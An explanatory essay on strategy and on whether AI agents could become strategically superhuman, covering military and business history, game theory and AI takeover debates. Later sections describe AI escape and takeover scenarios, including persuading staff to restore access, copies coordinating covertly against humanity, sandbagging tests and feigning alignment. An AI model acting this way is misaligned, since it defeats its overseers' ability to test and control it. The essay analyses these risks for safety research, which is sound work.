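# Strategically superhuman AI agents: what they would be and whether they can be built

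## What is strategy, and why is it hard?

Strategy is choosing goals, commitments and how to use resources over a long period, when the result also depends on what others do. Governments, armies, companies and political campaigns all practise it. The word took on its modern sense, distinct from tactics, in the 1770s, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *What is Strategy*, but the practice is much older. Imperial Rome, for example, had to decide where to station thirty legions.

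AI systems increasingly work as agents, choosing and carrying out actions to reach a goal instead of only answering questions. Researchers have begun to ask whether such an agent could become "strategically superhuman", meaning better than the best groups of people at real-world strategy. The answer depends on what strategy demands and why capable, well-informed people get it wrong.

### Strategy, tactics and execution

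Scholars of war have never agreed on one definition of strategy, as an article in Small Wars Journal points out. But later writers still use the distinction that the Prussian general Clausewitz made in *On War*, where he defined tactics as the use of forces in combat and strategy as the use of combats for the object of the war. A commander who sends a column down one bank of a river, so that any fight will take place on that side, has made a strategic choice. Choosing between the valley road and the ridge above it is then a tactical decision. Clausewitz admitted that some cases could count as either. Military Strategy Magazine offers a similar formula, in which policy determines the ends, strategy is the choice of ways, and armed force is the means, with assumptions filling in for what nobody can yet know about the future.

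Strategy is also different from execution, which is how well people carry out what a plan requires. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in *What is Strategy?* (1996) that companies often confuse the two. He used the term "operational effectiveness" for doing similar things better than rivals, and argued that such gains seldom last because rivals copy them. For example, American commercial printers all bought the same new equipment, ran their presses faster and cut their crews. Yet the industry leader R.R. Donnelley's profit margin fell from above 7% in the 1980s to below 4.6% in 1995, because the savings went to customers and equipment suppliers.

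Southwest Airlines, as Porter described it in 1996, had chosen to do different things from other airlines. It flew short, direct routes between midsize cities and secondary airports at low fares. It served no meals, assigned no seats, transferred no baggage to other airlines and flew only Boeing 737s, all of which helped its crews turn a plane around at the gate in 15 minutes. Continental Airlines tried to copy this on some routes with a service called Continental Lite, while remaining a full-service airline on others. Its planes waited for transferred baggage and sat in congested hubs. It could not offer the low fares and still pay travel agents standard commissions. Continental cut commissions on all its flights, which angered the agents it still needed, and it lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

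Much of what Continental copied from Southwest was easy to copy piece by piece, but the way the pieces fitted together was harder to copy. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that optimally guides the others. Southwest fits this definition well because its decisions about meals, aircraft and ticketing largely followed from its choice to offer short, cheap, direct flights. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, also a work of management research, distinguishes strategic decisions by their interdependence with other decisions made at the same time, with the decisions of other actors, and with decisions made at other times.

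Good execution can also serve a failing strategy, as in Germany's submarine campaign of 1917. By the winter of 1916–17, Germany faced enemies with more people and wealth, and a British blockade was restricting its food and fuel. Its U-boats could sink the merchant ships that supplied Britain, but an effective campaign meant attacking without warning and hitting neutral ships too. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) stresses that German leaders knew this might bring the United States into the war.

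Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the Admiralty Staff, argued for going ahead in a memorandum to the army command. Holtzendorff (1916) estimated that Britain depended on about 10.75 million tons of shipping. U-boats sinking 600,000 tons a month would destroy 3 million tons in five months. They would also frighten away two fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, another 1.2 million. Britain would lose 39% of its sea trade and have to sue for peace within that time, before the harvest of 1917.

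The campaign began on 1 February 1917, and the navy met its target. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* puts average sinkings at 629,862 tons a month over the first four months. But Britain did not sue for peace, the United States declared war in April, and Germany lost the war.

### Five sources of difficulty

Holtzendorff's staff worked from shipping registers, grain-trade papers, British newspapers and the record of parliamentary debates, but they could not look up how far the British state could reorganise its farms and its people's diet. In the memorandum, they assumed that Britain had neither the authority nor the popular discipline for rationing. Strategists normally face hidden information of this kind, and Clausewitz wrote of planning "in a mere twilight". Hidden information does not explain all of the German errors, however. The staff treated the 1916 American wheat crop of 640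 million bushels as typical, although Herwig puts the normal crop of the three preceding years at 900 million.

Other actors also respond. The British government gave county officials the power to make farmers plough up about a million acres of grassland in 1917. It stretched wheat flour with other flours, took control of most food imports and gathered merchant ships into convoys with naval escorts. Of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy, only 393 failed to arrive. Holtzendorff's staff had considered convoys and dismissed them. Many of the people best placed to judge had dismissed them too, and Gay records that London adopted the system over the Royal Navy's objections. Clausewitz called this feature of war "living reaction" and thought that it worked against any regular plan. A bridge engineer has to allow for floods, but floods don't adapt to the engineer's design.

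Strategy is hard partly because results come late and the early signs can mislead. A decision's horizon is the time, or number of steps, between the decision and the outcome by which people judge it. In the spring of 1917, German submarines were sinking as much shipping as planned, and both sides took this as a sign of German success. Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that April that the Germans would win unless the losses stopped, and that he could see no remedy. Tonnage sunk accurately measured how well Germany was carrying out the campaign throughout, but it was a poor guide to who was winning the war. America's entry into the war took even longer to have an effect. About 225,000 American soldiers had reached France by the end of 1917, and half a million were at the front by the summer of 1918. German generals advised the Kaiser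 that the war was lost only at the end of September 1918, some twenty months after the decision to launch the submarine campaign.

The situation also changes while a strategy is being carried out. Holtzendorff argued that Germany had to force a decision before August 1917 or face exhaustion. Within about two months of the start of the U-boat campaign, the Russian Empire collapsed for unrelated reasons. One of Germany's major enemies was failing just as the campaign brought the United States into the war against it. The historian Williamson Murray, cited in Small Wars Journal, defined strategy as "a constant adaptation to shifting conditions and circumstances".

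Finally, nobody can rerun a strategic decision to see how another choice would have turned out. According to Military Strategy Magazine, an army with enough space and time can correct a tactical mistake, but it can usually correct a strategic one only in time for the next war. Without a rerun, it is hard to learn even from a disaster. In 1919, Germany's National Assembly opened an inquiry into the U-boat decision and the failed peace efforts around it. Although the inquiry had access to ministry files and to the people responsible, one of the subcommittee's seven members wrote a dissent instead of signing the report.

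Later judgements of the U-boat campaign differ too. Winston Churchill wrote that it had brought the Allies close to collapse. Herwig thinks that it was never strong enough to succeed, since an average of only 32 boats were on patrol in 1917, and that its planners had misunderstood the British economy. Herwig has the better evidence, because harvest and shipping records show the planners' mistakes regardless of how the war ended. But those records cannot show what a campaign with three times as many boats would have done.

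Clausewitz concluded that a theory of strategy is harder to make than a theory of tactics, because strategy deals with what a battle achieves afterwards. That depends on people's motives, which are far harder to reduce to rules than the clash of weapons in the battle itself.

### The formal picture

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on one another, offers a way to state the problem exactly. An agent picks a policy: a rule that goes from everything it has observed so far to what it does next. "Keep fares low until a rival matches them, then add routes" is a policy. Each period brings a payoff, which may be profit, territory or anything else the agent values, and the agent wants the policy with the highest expected total. For an agent with policy π, facing others whose policies are σ, over T periods, that total is

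V(π, σ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the payoff in the first period, and so on. "Expected" means an average over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability.

All five difficulties appear in this line. The agent observes only part of the situation, so its policy must rely on incomplete information. Its payoff depends partly on the others' policies, σ. Large payoffs may arrive only in the last periods. The probabilities used to compute the average can change over time. The average covers many possible histories, but a real strategist lives through only one.

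The σ does the most to separate strategy from ordinary planning. If the others' policies never changed, the agent could treat them as part of its environment and solve a single-agent problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this simplification is exact in that case but fails when the other agents are learning. The agent's own moves make the problem harder because they change what the others see, and therefore what they learn, as *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) explains.

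In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both players can gain or both can lose, as when two airlines lose money in a price war. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

In two-player zero-sum games, an opponent cannot exploit an equilibrium policy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains in its chapter on such games. A player can therefore follow one without predicting what the opponent will do. Most business and politics is general-sum or has more than two players, and an equilibrium policy does not offer the same guarantee in those settings.

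Strategic reasoning is working out what to do by predicting how others will act and respond. A person can do it well without the power to act on the answer. In one guessing game, for example, eleven people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everybody guessed at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be 33. If everybody reasoned that far, the best guess would be 22, then 15, and so on. The only equilibrium is for all eleven to choose 0. But *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) reports that human players typically reason no more than two steps ahead and rarely get to 0. Someone who plays 0 against ordinary people will usually lose to someone who correctly predicts how far the others will reason.

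### A choice between two plans

Suppose a company has to choose between two three-year plans. Plan A is safe. Plan B loses money at first and then pays well, unless a rival copies it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Plan B, rival does not copy | −10 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Plan B, rival copies | −10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the rival copies. Plan B is then worth 50 × (1 − q) + 0 × q, or 50 − 50q. That beats Plan A's 30 only if q is below 0.4.

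The company can't learn q by studying its own costs, and better cost estimates wouldn't help much. If the first-year loss turned out to be 12 instead of 10, Plan B would be worth 2 less and the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.36. But if the company estimated q at 0.3 when it was really 0.5, it would value Plan B at 35 instead of 25 and choose the wrong plan.

To estimate q, the company has to look at the choice from the rival's side. A rival that would profit from copying will copy, so the company should choose Plan A. A rival in Continental's position, with an existing business that copying would damage, does better not to copy, so the company should choose Plan B. Each of these pairs of policies is an equilibrium, and the company usually cannot tell which kind of rival it faces.

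A rival that would lose by copying might still threaten to do it. If the company believes the threat and settles for Plan A, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. This outcome is therefore also an equilibrium, and it leaves the company with 30 instead of 50. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which of the two will occur.

Suppose the company puts q at 0.2, chooses Plan B, and the rival copies it. The company earns nothing in three years. Its estimate may still have been right, since an event with a probability of 0.2 happens one time in five. The copying is some evidence for an adviser who had put q at 0.6, because it was three times as likely if that adviser was correct. Closer estimates are much harder to tell apart. An adviser who says 0.3 and one who says 0.5 recommend opposite plans, yet a single act of copying favours the second by only five to three. Telling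 them apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take around forty comparable launches, each three years long. If the company chooses Plan A, it earns its 30 but learns nothing about q, because the rival has nothing to copy.

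## What would make an AI agent strategically superhuman?

The idea of a strategically superhuman agent comes from Ben Weinstein-Raun's *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a February 2025 essay on the AI discussion forum LessWrong. Weinstein-Raun argues that once AI agents are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action", people could no longer win back control of their future from them, unless people had already taken certain precautions. Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith had already described related abilities, but Weinstein-Raun proposed making this one the main threshold to watch.

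### The proposal

Weinstein-Raun treats strategic skill as a broad family of abilities whose value depends on the situation. World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have them. In today's world, an agent would need at least to model and predict some broad domain, and above all to predict people, individually and in groups. It would need social skills such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building. It would also need to plan and gather resources over years, adjusting its plans as circumstances changed.

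More familiar thresholds, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, don't specify which abilities would be dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. "Superintelligence" usually means intelligence far beyond that of people. Under a strict definition of AGI, a system that could not solve a Rubik's Cube with physical hands would not qualify. Weinstein-Raun points out that this inability would hardly limit the system's power, since it could pay or persuade a person to solve the cube.

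*When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* similarly argues that many of the abilities people care about do not require fully general reasoning. When a chess program first beat the world's best players, those players probably still had better intuition for the game. An AI might likewise outmanoeuvre a government while lacking many of a good minister's abilities.

The choice of threshold also greatly affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, co-authored by Weinstein-Raun, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that part of the gap arises because full automation also requires the economy to put the machines to work. By early 2026, prediction-market forecasts for AGI had moved to the 2030s. None of these dates is a forecast of when an AI could win a long contest against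 a capable government.

An AI that exceeded the best people in every domain would exceed them at strategy. But it would also have many abilities that strategy does not require, and Weinstein-Raun thinks some of those might be harder to build than strategic ones. Strategic superiority could therefore come before AGI. It could also come after AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. That speed would leave little time for practice with real people, so the system would have to learn about them almost entirely from other data. Weinstein-Raun doubts that this would prevent superhuman strategy, but does not rule out that it could.

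Weinstein-Raun concedes that the new term is as vague as the old ones and hopes to sharpen it. The case for using it anyway is that it comes closer to the source of the danger. Weinstein-Raun especially fears projects to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs most obviously require strategic ability.

### Why action counts and reasoning alone does not

According to Weinstein-Raun, people could build such agents without losing control if the agents' goals were compatible with human interests, or if people modeled the agents' capabilities "increasingly accurately" and enforced limits on them. If someone created an agent that met neither condition, Weinstein-Raun would say humanity lost that day. People might live on for a while, but "more like pawns than players", until the agent had machines to do the physical work it had needed people for.

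One commenter objected by imagining a programmer who builds a small agent on a laptop and gives it a little money. The agent satisfies neither condition and does little with the money, and humanity has clearly not lost. The commenter also doubted that an AI with good strategic reasoning would quickly dominate, because its human rivals would be using plenty of other AI systems.

Weinstein-Raun replied that the definition concerns action in a real situation, so good reasoning alone does not meet it. An AI that could not affect anything outside a simulated world would have no strategic power, however well it reasoned. The agent on the laptop would qualify only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. The words "increasingly accurately" were included for a similar reason: people don't need to understand or restrain systems that are obviously much worse than people at strategy.

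This deals with the laptop case, but it makes the threshold a late warning. Gathering resources is one of the skills on Weinstein-Raun's list, and an agent good enough at it would not lack resources for long. A government that waited until the agent had the resources of a major power would learn of the danger only after the agent had done much of what the government feared.

Testing how well an agent can turn few resources into many would give a better warning. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, described such a test among its plans for 2026 in *Help keep AI under human control*. To pass, an AI has to obtain computing power, or money to rent it, and then use it to run copies of itself, while getting past defences that block automated users and competing with others for the same resources.

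Another commenter noticed that the standard changes. If people gain strategic ability by using better AI, the best human groups improve too, and an AI agent might never overtake them, however powerful it became. Weinstein-Raun accepted this, noting that human strategic ability has always changed and that crowdfunding, for example, made new kinds of coordination possible. The commenter then suggested that keeping people ahead might be the most obvious solution. Weinstein-Raun thought this was possible in principle but was not very hopeful, because an AI could adopt many of the same improvements.

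Weinstein-Raun called this "strategy-stealing", a term AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had explained in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with different goals from people's could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the people form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence.

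Weinstein-Raun applies the idea in reverse, with the AI copying people. An AI can copy anything it can buy or run, such as forecasting software, though Weinstein-Raun makes an exception for improvements to human bodies, such as brain implants. But some strategies depend on working with others who share one's values, and Christiano notes that a majority can copy these from a minority but not the reverse. An AI could run a crowdfunding campaign, but it would have to find enough people willing to pay for what it wanted, or deceive people into paying. Christiano adds that a large human coalition can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. Weinstein-Raun's reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that better tools alone would keep people ahead, but much less reason to doubt that cooperation would.

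### Four settings

People can agree on the wording of the definition and still disagree about whether a particular AI meets it. To get a definite answer, they have to specify the comparison group, the resources each side has, the domain, and whether they are measuring reasoning or results.

Let V(A, R) be the total payoff that agent A can expect in the chosen domain if it starts with resources R. Let V(G, S) be what a human group G can expect if it pursues the same goal with resources S. The agent is strategically superhuman if

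V(A, R) > V(G, S) for every group G in the comparison.

The inequality compares the two sides' skill if they start with equal resources, and their power if each starts with what it really has. Power is closer to what Weinstein-Raun intends. Suppose that in one year an agent on a laptop turns $1,000 into $1,200, while an investment fund turns $10 billion into $10.5 billion. The agent's return is four times as high, but it gains only $200 while the fund gains $500 million. The agent's record also doesn't prove that it would do better with the fund's money, because trades that work with $1,000 may fail with $10 billion, where purchases are large enough to move prices.

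An agent could be compared with the best company, the best government, or an alliance that forms to oppose it. It might beat each of these groups separately and still lose to several of them acting together. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against predictions of AI doom, said that an agent's chance of taking control depends mostly on its capabilities relative to those of other agents. If that is right, a test of whether an agent is dangerous has to compare it with everyone who would resist it, including the AI systems they would use.

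An AI may be excellent in one domain and poor in another. Palisade Research has concentrated on hacking, where AI agents face real opponents and testers can measure progress. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had finished ahead of 93% of the human competitors in elite hacking contests. Even an AI that always won such contests might be unable to hold a coalition government together. The most important domains for judging danger are those where success brings power elsewhere, as making money does and gaining control of computer networks might.

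Testers can measure an agent's reasoning by asking it for plans and predictions, which is much quicker than waiting for results. But these tests don't measure what the agent can do in the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates strategic competence from general capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and persistence. It points out that two identical models can carry different risks if one runs in isolation and the other can use tools and talk to people.

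These settings make it easier to judge three cases that seem to support different definitions. In all three, the AI reasons about strategy better than any human group.

| | Measured by reasoning | Measured by results, with present resources | What could change the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a laptop, with no money | Superhuman | Far below the best groups | It gains money, computing power or allies |
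| Adviser with no power to act | Superhuman | No results of its own | Someone carries out whatever it recommends |
| Agent with $10 billion | Superhuman | Perhaps above the best companies, but not above a large state | It gains allies or control of institutions |

The adviser is the hardest to classify. A system that only answers questions is not an agent, but it can affect the world through a person who acts on its answers, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as a form of access. If a president follows every recommendation without checking it, the adviser is in effect choosing the government's actions. But a president who sets the goals and turns down bad advice is still the strategist, and the adviser is a very good tool. Whether people with such tools could keep pace with an independent AI strategist is a separate question.

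The $10 billion figure comes from the commenter who raised the laptop objection and remained unconvinced by Weinstein-Raun's reply. The commenter thought that even the best human groups are not very powerful without large resources, but granted that an AI with better strategy than people and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage". Doing a fair bit of damage falls well short of taking control from humanity. A large state spends many times $10 billion every year and can also tax, conscript and make laws. But the agent's better strategy might be decisive against other companies with $10 billion.

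Greater skill does not always bring an agent more resources. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people may give less access to a system they consider too capable. A client might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI because the client can be more confident that the human can't hack the accounts.

### Keeping control of such agents

That caution and Weinstein-Raun's condition about limits both work only if people can tell how capable an agent is. *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, September 2024) offered payment for evidence for and against 21 claims about AI. One claim was that a strategic AI will try to appear either aligned with human goals or incapable of harming people, whether or not it is. The paper gave research on "sandbagging", in which AI systems deliberately do badly on tests, as an example of relevant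 evidence. If the claim is right, tests will become less reliable as agents approach the level at which accurate testing matters most.

Weinstein-Raun writes that developers would also need to identify and restrict every set of capabilities that would be enough for an agent to escape. For example, cutting off an agent's internet access achieves little if the agent can persuade an employee to restore it.

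The condition about goals raises the problem of specifying what people want. Mohsen, a later commenter, drew on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig to propose a third option, agents that know they do not know their objective. Such an agent would act cautiously, ask permission and defer to people while it learned their preferences. Mohsen preferred this to both original conditions, arguing that nobody can fully specify human interests and that smarter agents can find ways around fixed limits. But the proposal is better understood as one way to satisfy the condition about goals, because the agent still has to care about what people want and its developers still have to train it to do so. It does remove the need to write down everything people want in advance.

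Checking each agent's goals separately may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that have skipped proper procedures, harmed other agents or destroyed shared resources to get materials faster. It concludes that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". Developers relying on compatible goals would therefore have to test how their agents behave together.

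Both conditions could also fail without human extinction. Milan W, commenting on Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's list, suggested that a very advanced AI might find it easier to take minerals from asteroids and energy from orbit than to fight over what people already use. It might also care slightly about leaving an independent humanity on Earth. People would then survive but lose almost all influence over the future beyond Earth.

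### Does existential risk have to wait for strategic ability?

Weinstein-Raun claims that existential risks from AI will come "no sooner than" strategically human-level agents, but probably soon after them. Human-level is a lower bar than superhuman. Sienicki and Sienicki define an existential outcome as one that permanently destroys or drastically reduces humanity's future potential. It could be extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

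The claim is close to true by definition for a single agent that has to overcome organised human resistance, because an agent that defeats the best human groups in a long struggle is at least their equal at strategic action. A counterexample would have to be a danger that does not depend on any one agent winning such a struggle.

One candidate is a very large number of AIs that are each no better than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2022 on the blog Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky imagined an AI that could do roughly anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it might take 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy might take 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained the AI could then use the same amount of computing to run copies for

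10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing used to train the AI is enough to run 300 million copies of it for a year each. By comparison, the world has about five billion people of working age. The number of copies depends on how much more computing it takes to train the AI than to run it. If each copy needed ten times as much computing and the amount used for training stayed the same, there would be 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware.

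To ask whether the AIs could win, Karnofsky assumed that they would work together against humanity. Karnofsky answered the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or could make it look as though they were still doing their normal work. Karnofsky returned to the argument in a 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, whose title refers to AIs taking over "even if they're no smarter than humans".

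This argument contradicts Weinstein-Raun's claim only if "strategically human-level" requires each copy to match the best human groups on its own. If the term means as good as a capable person, each copy already meets the standard. If it means as good as the best human groups, a single copy falls short, but hundreds of millions of copies that can secretly organise a revolt and carry it through together act as a very capable strategist. The argument does give a good reason not to test copies separately against the standard of the best groups.

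The same problem arises with groups of less general systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents with different skills could together take strategic actions that no single member could take alone, much as a company can. In their example, one agent divides up the work of a financial report, while others search for news, extract figures from documents and analyse trends. They warn that people might not immediately notice when such a network had acquired general intelligence. If the whole network counts as an agent, Weinstein-Raun's claim still holds, but the threshold becomes much harder to observe.

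When people misuse AI, they can supply the strategy themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even an AI with little autonomy could assist a harmful user. It is unclear whether Weinstein-Raun's claim covers such misuse. Its wording, "existential risks from AI", would include a person using AI to design a weapon, but the essay as a whole is about risks from AI agents, and if the claim is only about those, it doesn't cover misuse. Even on the broader reading, a terrible attack would not be enough to refute the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people are spread widely across the world and may be able to adapt, so anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or recover. The broader claim is false if AI can help someone cause permanent harm on that scale before it is any good at strategy.

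Accidents could count against the claim even on the narrower reading. An agent that controls something sufficiently dangerous might do enormous damage through a single mistake, without a long-term plan or any human opposition to overcome. As with misuse, the damage would have to be permanent to count.

Gradual delegation is a more serious counterexample. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any AI trying to take it. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would be outcompeted by those that delegated to AI. Governments now have a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them, because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to do so, much as some states that live on oil revenue are less responsive to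 their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people at almost everything, including decisions about investment and supply chains, so some strategically capable agents would probably exist by the end of their scenario. But a system can be more competitive without being a better strategist. A company might hand its purchasing to an AI that made slightly worse choices than its managers but cost a hundredth as much. Thousands of such systems, each with a narrow job, could displace people without any system planning years ahead. Because the harm would come from AI and be permanent, the scenario counts against Weinstein-Raun's claim as written.

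The strongest reply for Weinstein-Raun is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technological change as well as adapting to it, and Jedlička expects conflict over AI to redirect or reverse some of these trends. That makes the scenario less likely, but it would defend Weinstein-Raun's claim only if overcoming the resistance required a strategically capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to overcome much of the resistance themselves, by using their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

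## How does strategic ability differ from other abilities?

Weinstein-Raun's threshold is useful only if people can tell strategic ability apart from other things AI systems do well. Several writers have drawn that line in different places. Five tasks help to compare where they draw it: proving a theorem, designing a bridge, forecasting an election, persuading a voter and running a company.

### Where the line falls

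In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises what each is for. The AI would use strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition. It would use social manipulation to win support, hacking to steal money and hardware, technology research to produce weapons and surveillance, economic productivity to earn money, and intelligence amplification to make itself smarter. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, which is harder than outperforming the best human groups.

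On this list, designing a bridge is closest to technology research, and persuading a voter is social manipulation. Running a company would require strategizing, economic productivity and social manipulation. Weinstein-Raun defines strategic skill more broadly, to include persuasion.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) separates skill at strategy from knowledge of how power works. He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They also have "strategic awareness", meaning that this model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried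 to stop people from turning it off.

The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans very well but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Awareness can also exist without skill, as in a historian who understands coups but could never organise one. Proving a theorem or designing a bridge doesn't require strategic awareness. An election forecaster needs some knowledge of how politicians win power, but it has strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense only if it uses that knowledge in its own plans. For the same reason, a language model that writes a business plan on request is not necessarily planning anything.

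The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, sort tasks by when people can judge the result. Software developers and engineers produce work that others can evaluate on its own merits. Leaders of companies and countries choose strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. Designing a bridge belongs in the first group, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design's stability before anyone builds it. Barak and Edelman also count choosing stocks for next week's return as a short-term task, so forecasting next week's election would be one too.

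One reader objected that science also needs long-term plans. Hamilton had outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many companies think mainly about the next quarter. This is a good objection to classifying whole professions, but the distinction still works for single tasks, since mathematicians can check a finished proof when they receive it but can't check a research programme that way.

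*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) separates judging from acting. It describes an "AI intellectual" as software that would analyse strategy and make complex judgements at least as well as human experts. Such software might identify Microsoft's strategic mistakes, or the public companies that should fire their chief executives, and leave others to act on its findings. It could also forecast an election and recommend a message to a campaign, but someone else would talk to voters.

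Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, contrasts strategic competence with philosophical competence, which is skill at questions that have no agreed method for settling them, such as what is ultimately worth wanting. In a company, how to beat a rival is a strategic question, while how much the welfare of future generations should count is a philosophical one. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai (2026) points out that both depend on human evaluation because reality gives little or no feedback. Dai thinks strategy may still be much easier to teach an AI, because the target is clearer and developers can work up to it from smaller strategic problems.

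The table applies all five lines to the five tasks.

| Task | Closest of Bostrom's superpowers | Needs knowledge of how power works? | Can be judged on delivery? | Work for an AI intellectual? | Strategic or philosophical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Technology research, if any | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| Designing a bridge | Technology research | No | Yes | Only whether to build it | Neither |
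| Forecasting an election | Helps with strategizing | Some | Soon afterwards | Yes | Helps with strategy |
| Persuading a voter | Social manipulation | Very little | Soon afterwards | Only choosing the message | Both: what works, and what is right |
| Running a company | Strategizing, with others | Yes | No | Only judging its strategy | Both: how to win, and what for |

Every way of drawing the line counts running a company as at least partly strategic and proving a theorem as not strategic. The election forecast and the voter are classified differently depending on the line, because each involves predicting people but neither requires a long plan. Barak and Edelman use their line to argue that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, and that an AI could therefore excel at all three without being fit to lead.

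Under Carlsmith's definition, an AI that was superhuman at hacking, made plans and understood power would be worth worrying about even if it had no special talent for strategy. Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold can be both necessary and sufficient for danger.

### One skill or a bundle?

Human careers give some support to Weinstein-Raun's view that strategic skill is a family of abilities. Barak and Edelman mention Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple but was much less successful at NeXT, another computer company. If strategy were one general skill, success ought to carry over more reliably. But luck or differences in the companies' resources could explain any single case.

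An executive's long record of success may be weak evidence of strategic skill. Gooen writes, without giving a source, that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and infers that companies select them for many other skills. If the figure is roughly right, an AI could become better at strategy than most chief executives and still be worse at the job as a whole.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) why a bundle of this kind is hard to measure. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they argue that any way of combining performance across them into one score is arbitrary, because another equally plausible way would give a very different result.

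Rankings of strategic ability also depend on how the component skills are weighted. Suppose system A scores 9 for prediction, 3 for persuasion and 6 for planning, while system B scores 5, 7 and 5. With equal weights, A averages 6 and B about 5.7. If persuasion counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A gets 5.25 and B gets 6. An investment fund might reasonably use the first weighting and a political campaign the second. Naming a specific contest removes the need to choose weights, since the contest determines how much each skill matters. This is one more reason to define a strategically superhuman agent by its results in a stated domain.

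Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, sometimes within the same domain. If so, a system could be excellent at mathematics and poor at strategy, and its ability to prove theorems would not show that it could run a company. One absurd decision as a manager would not show that it was unable to run one either, just as falling for an optical illusion does not show that a person lacks general intelligence.

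In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they have achieved nothing comparable in running a real company. A commenter on Goldhaber (2026), *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI needs far more data to learn than people do, so it excels where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, and lags in philosophy and long-term strategy.

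Some of the contrast probably comes from how long it takes to judge results. A computer can check a formal proof soon after an AI writes it, but an AI that is an excellent strategist could run a company for several months and have almost no results to show. The lack of a famous AI success in management is therefore weaker evidence against AI's strategic ability than a lack of new theorems would have been against its mathematical ability.

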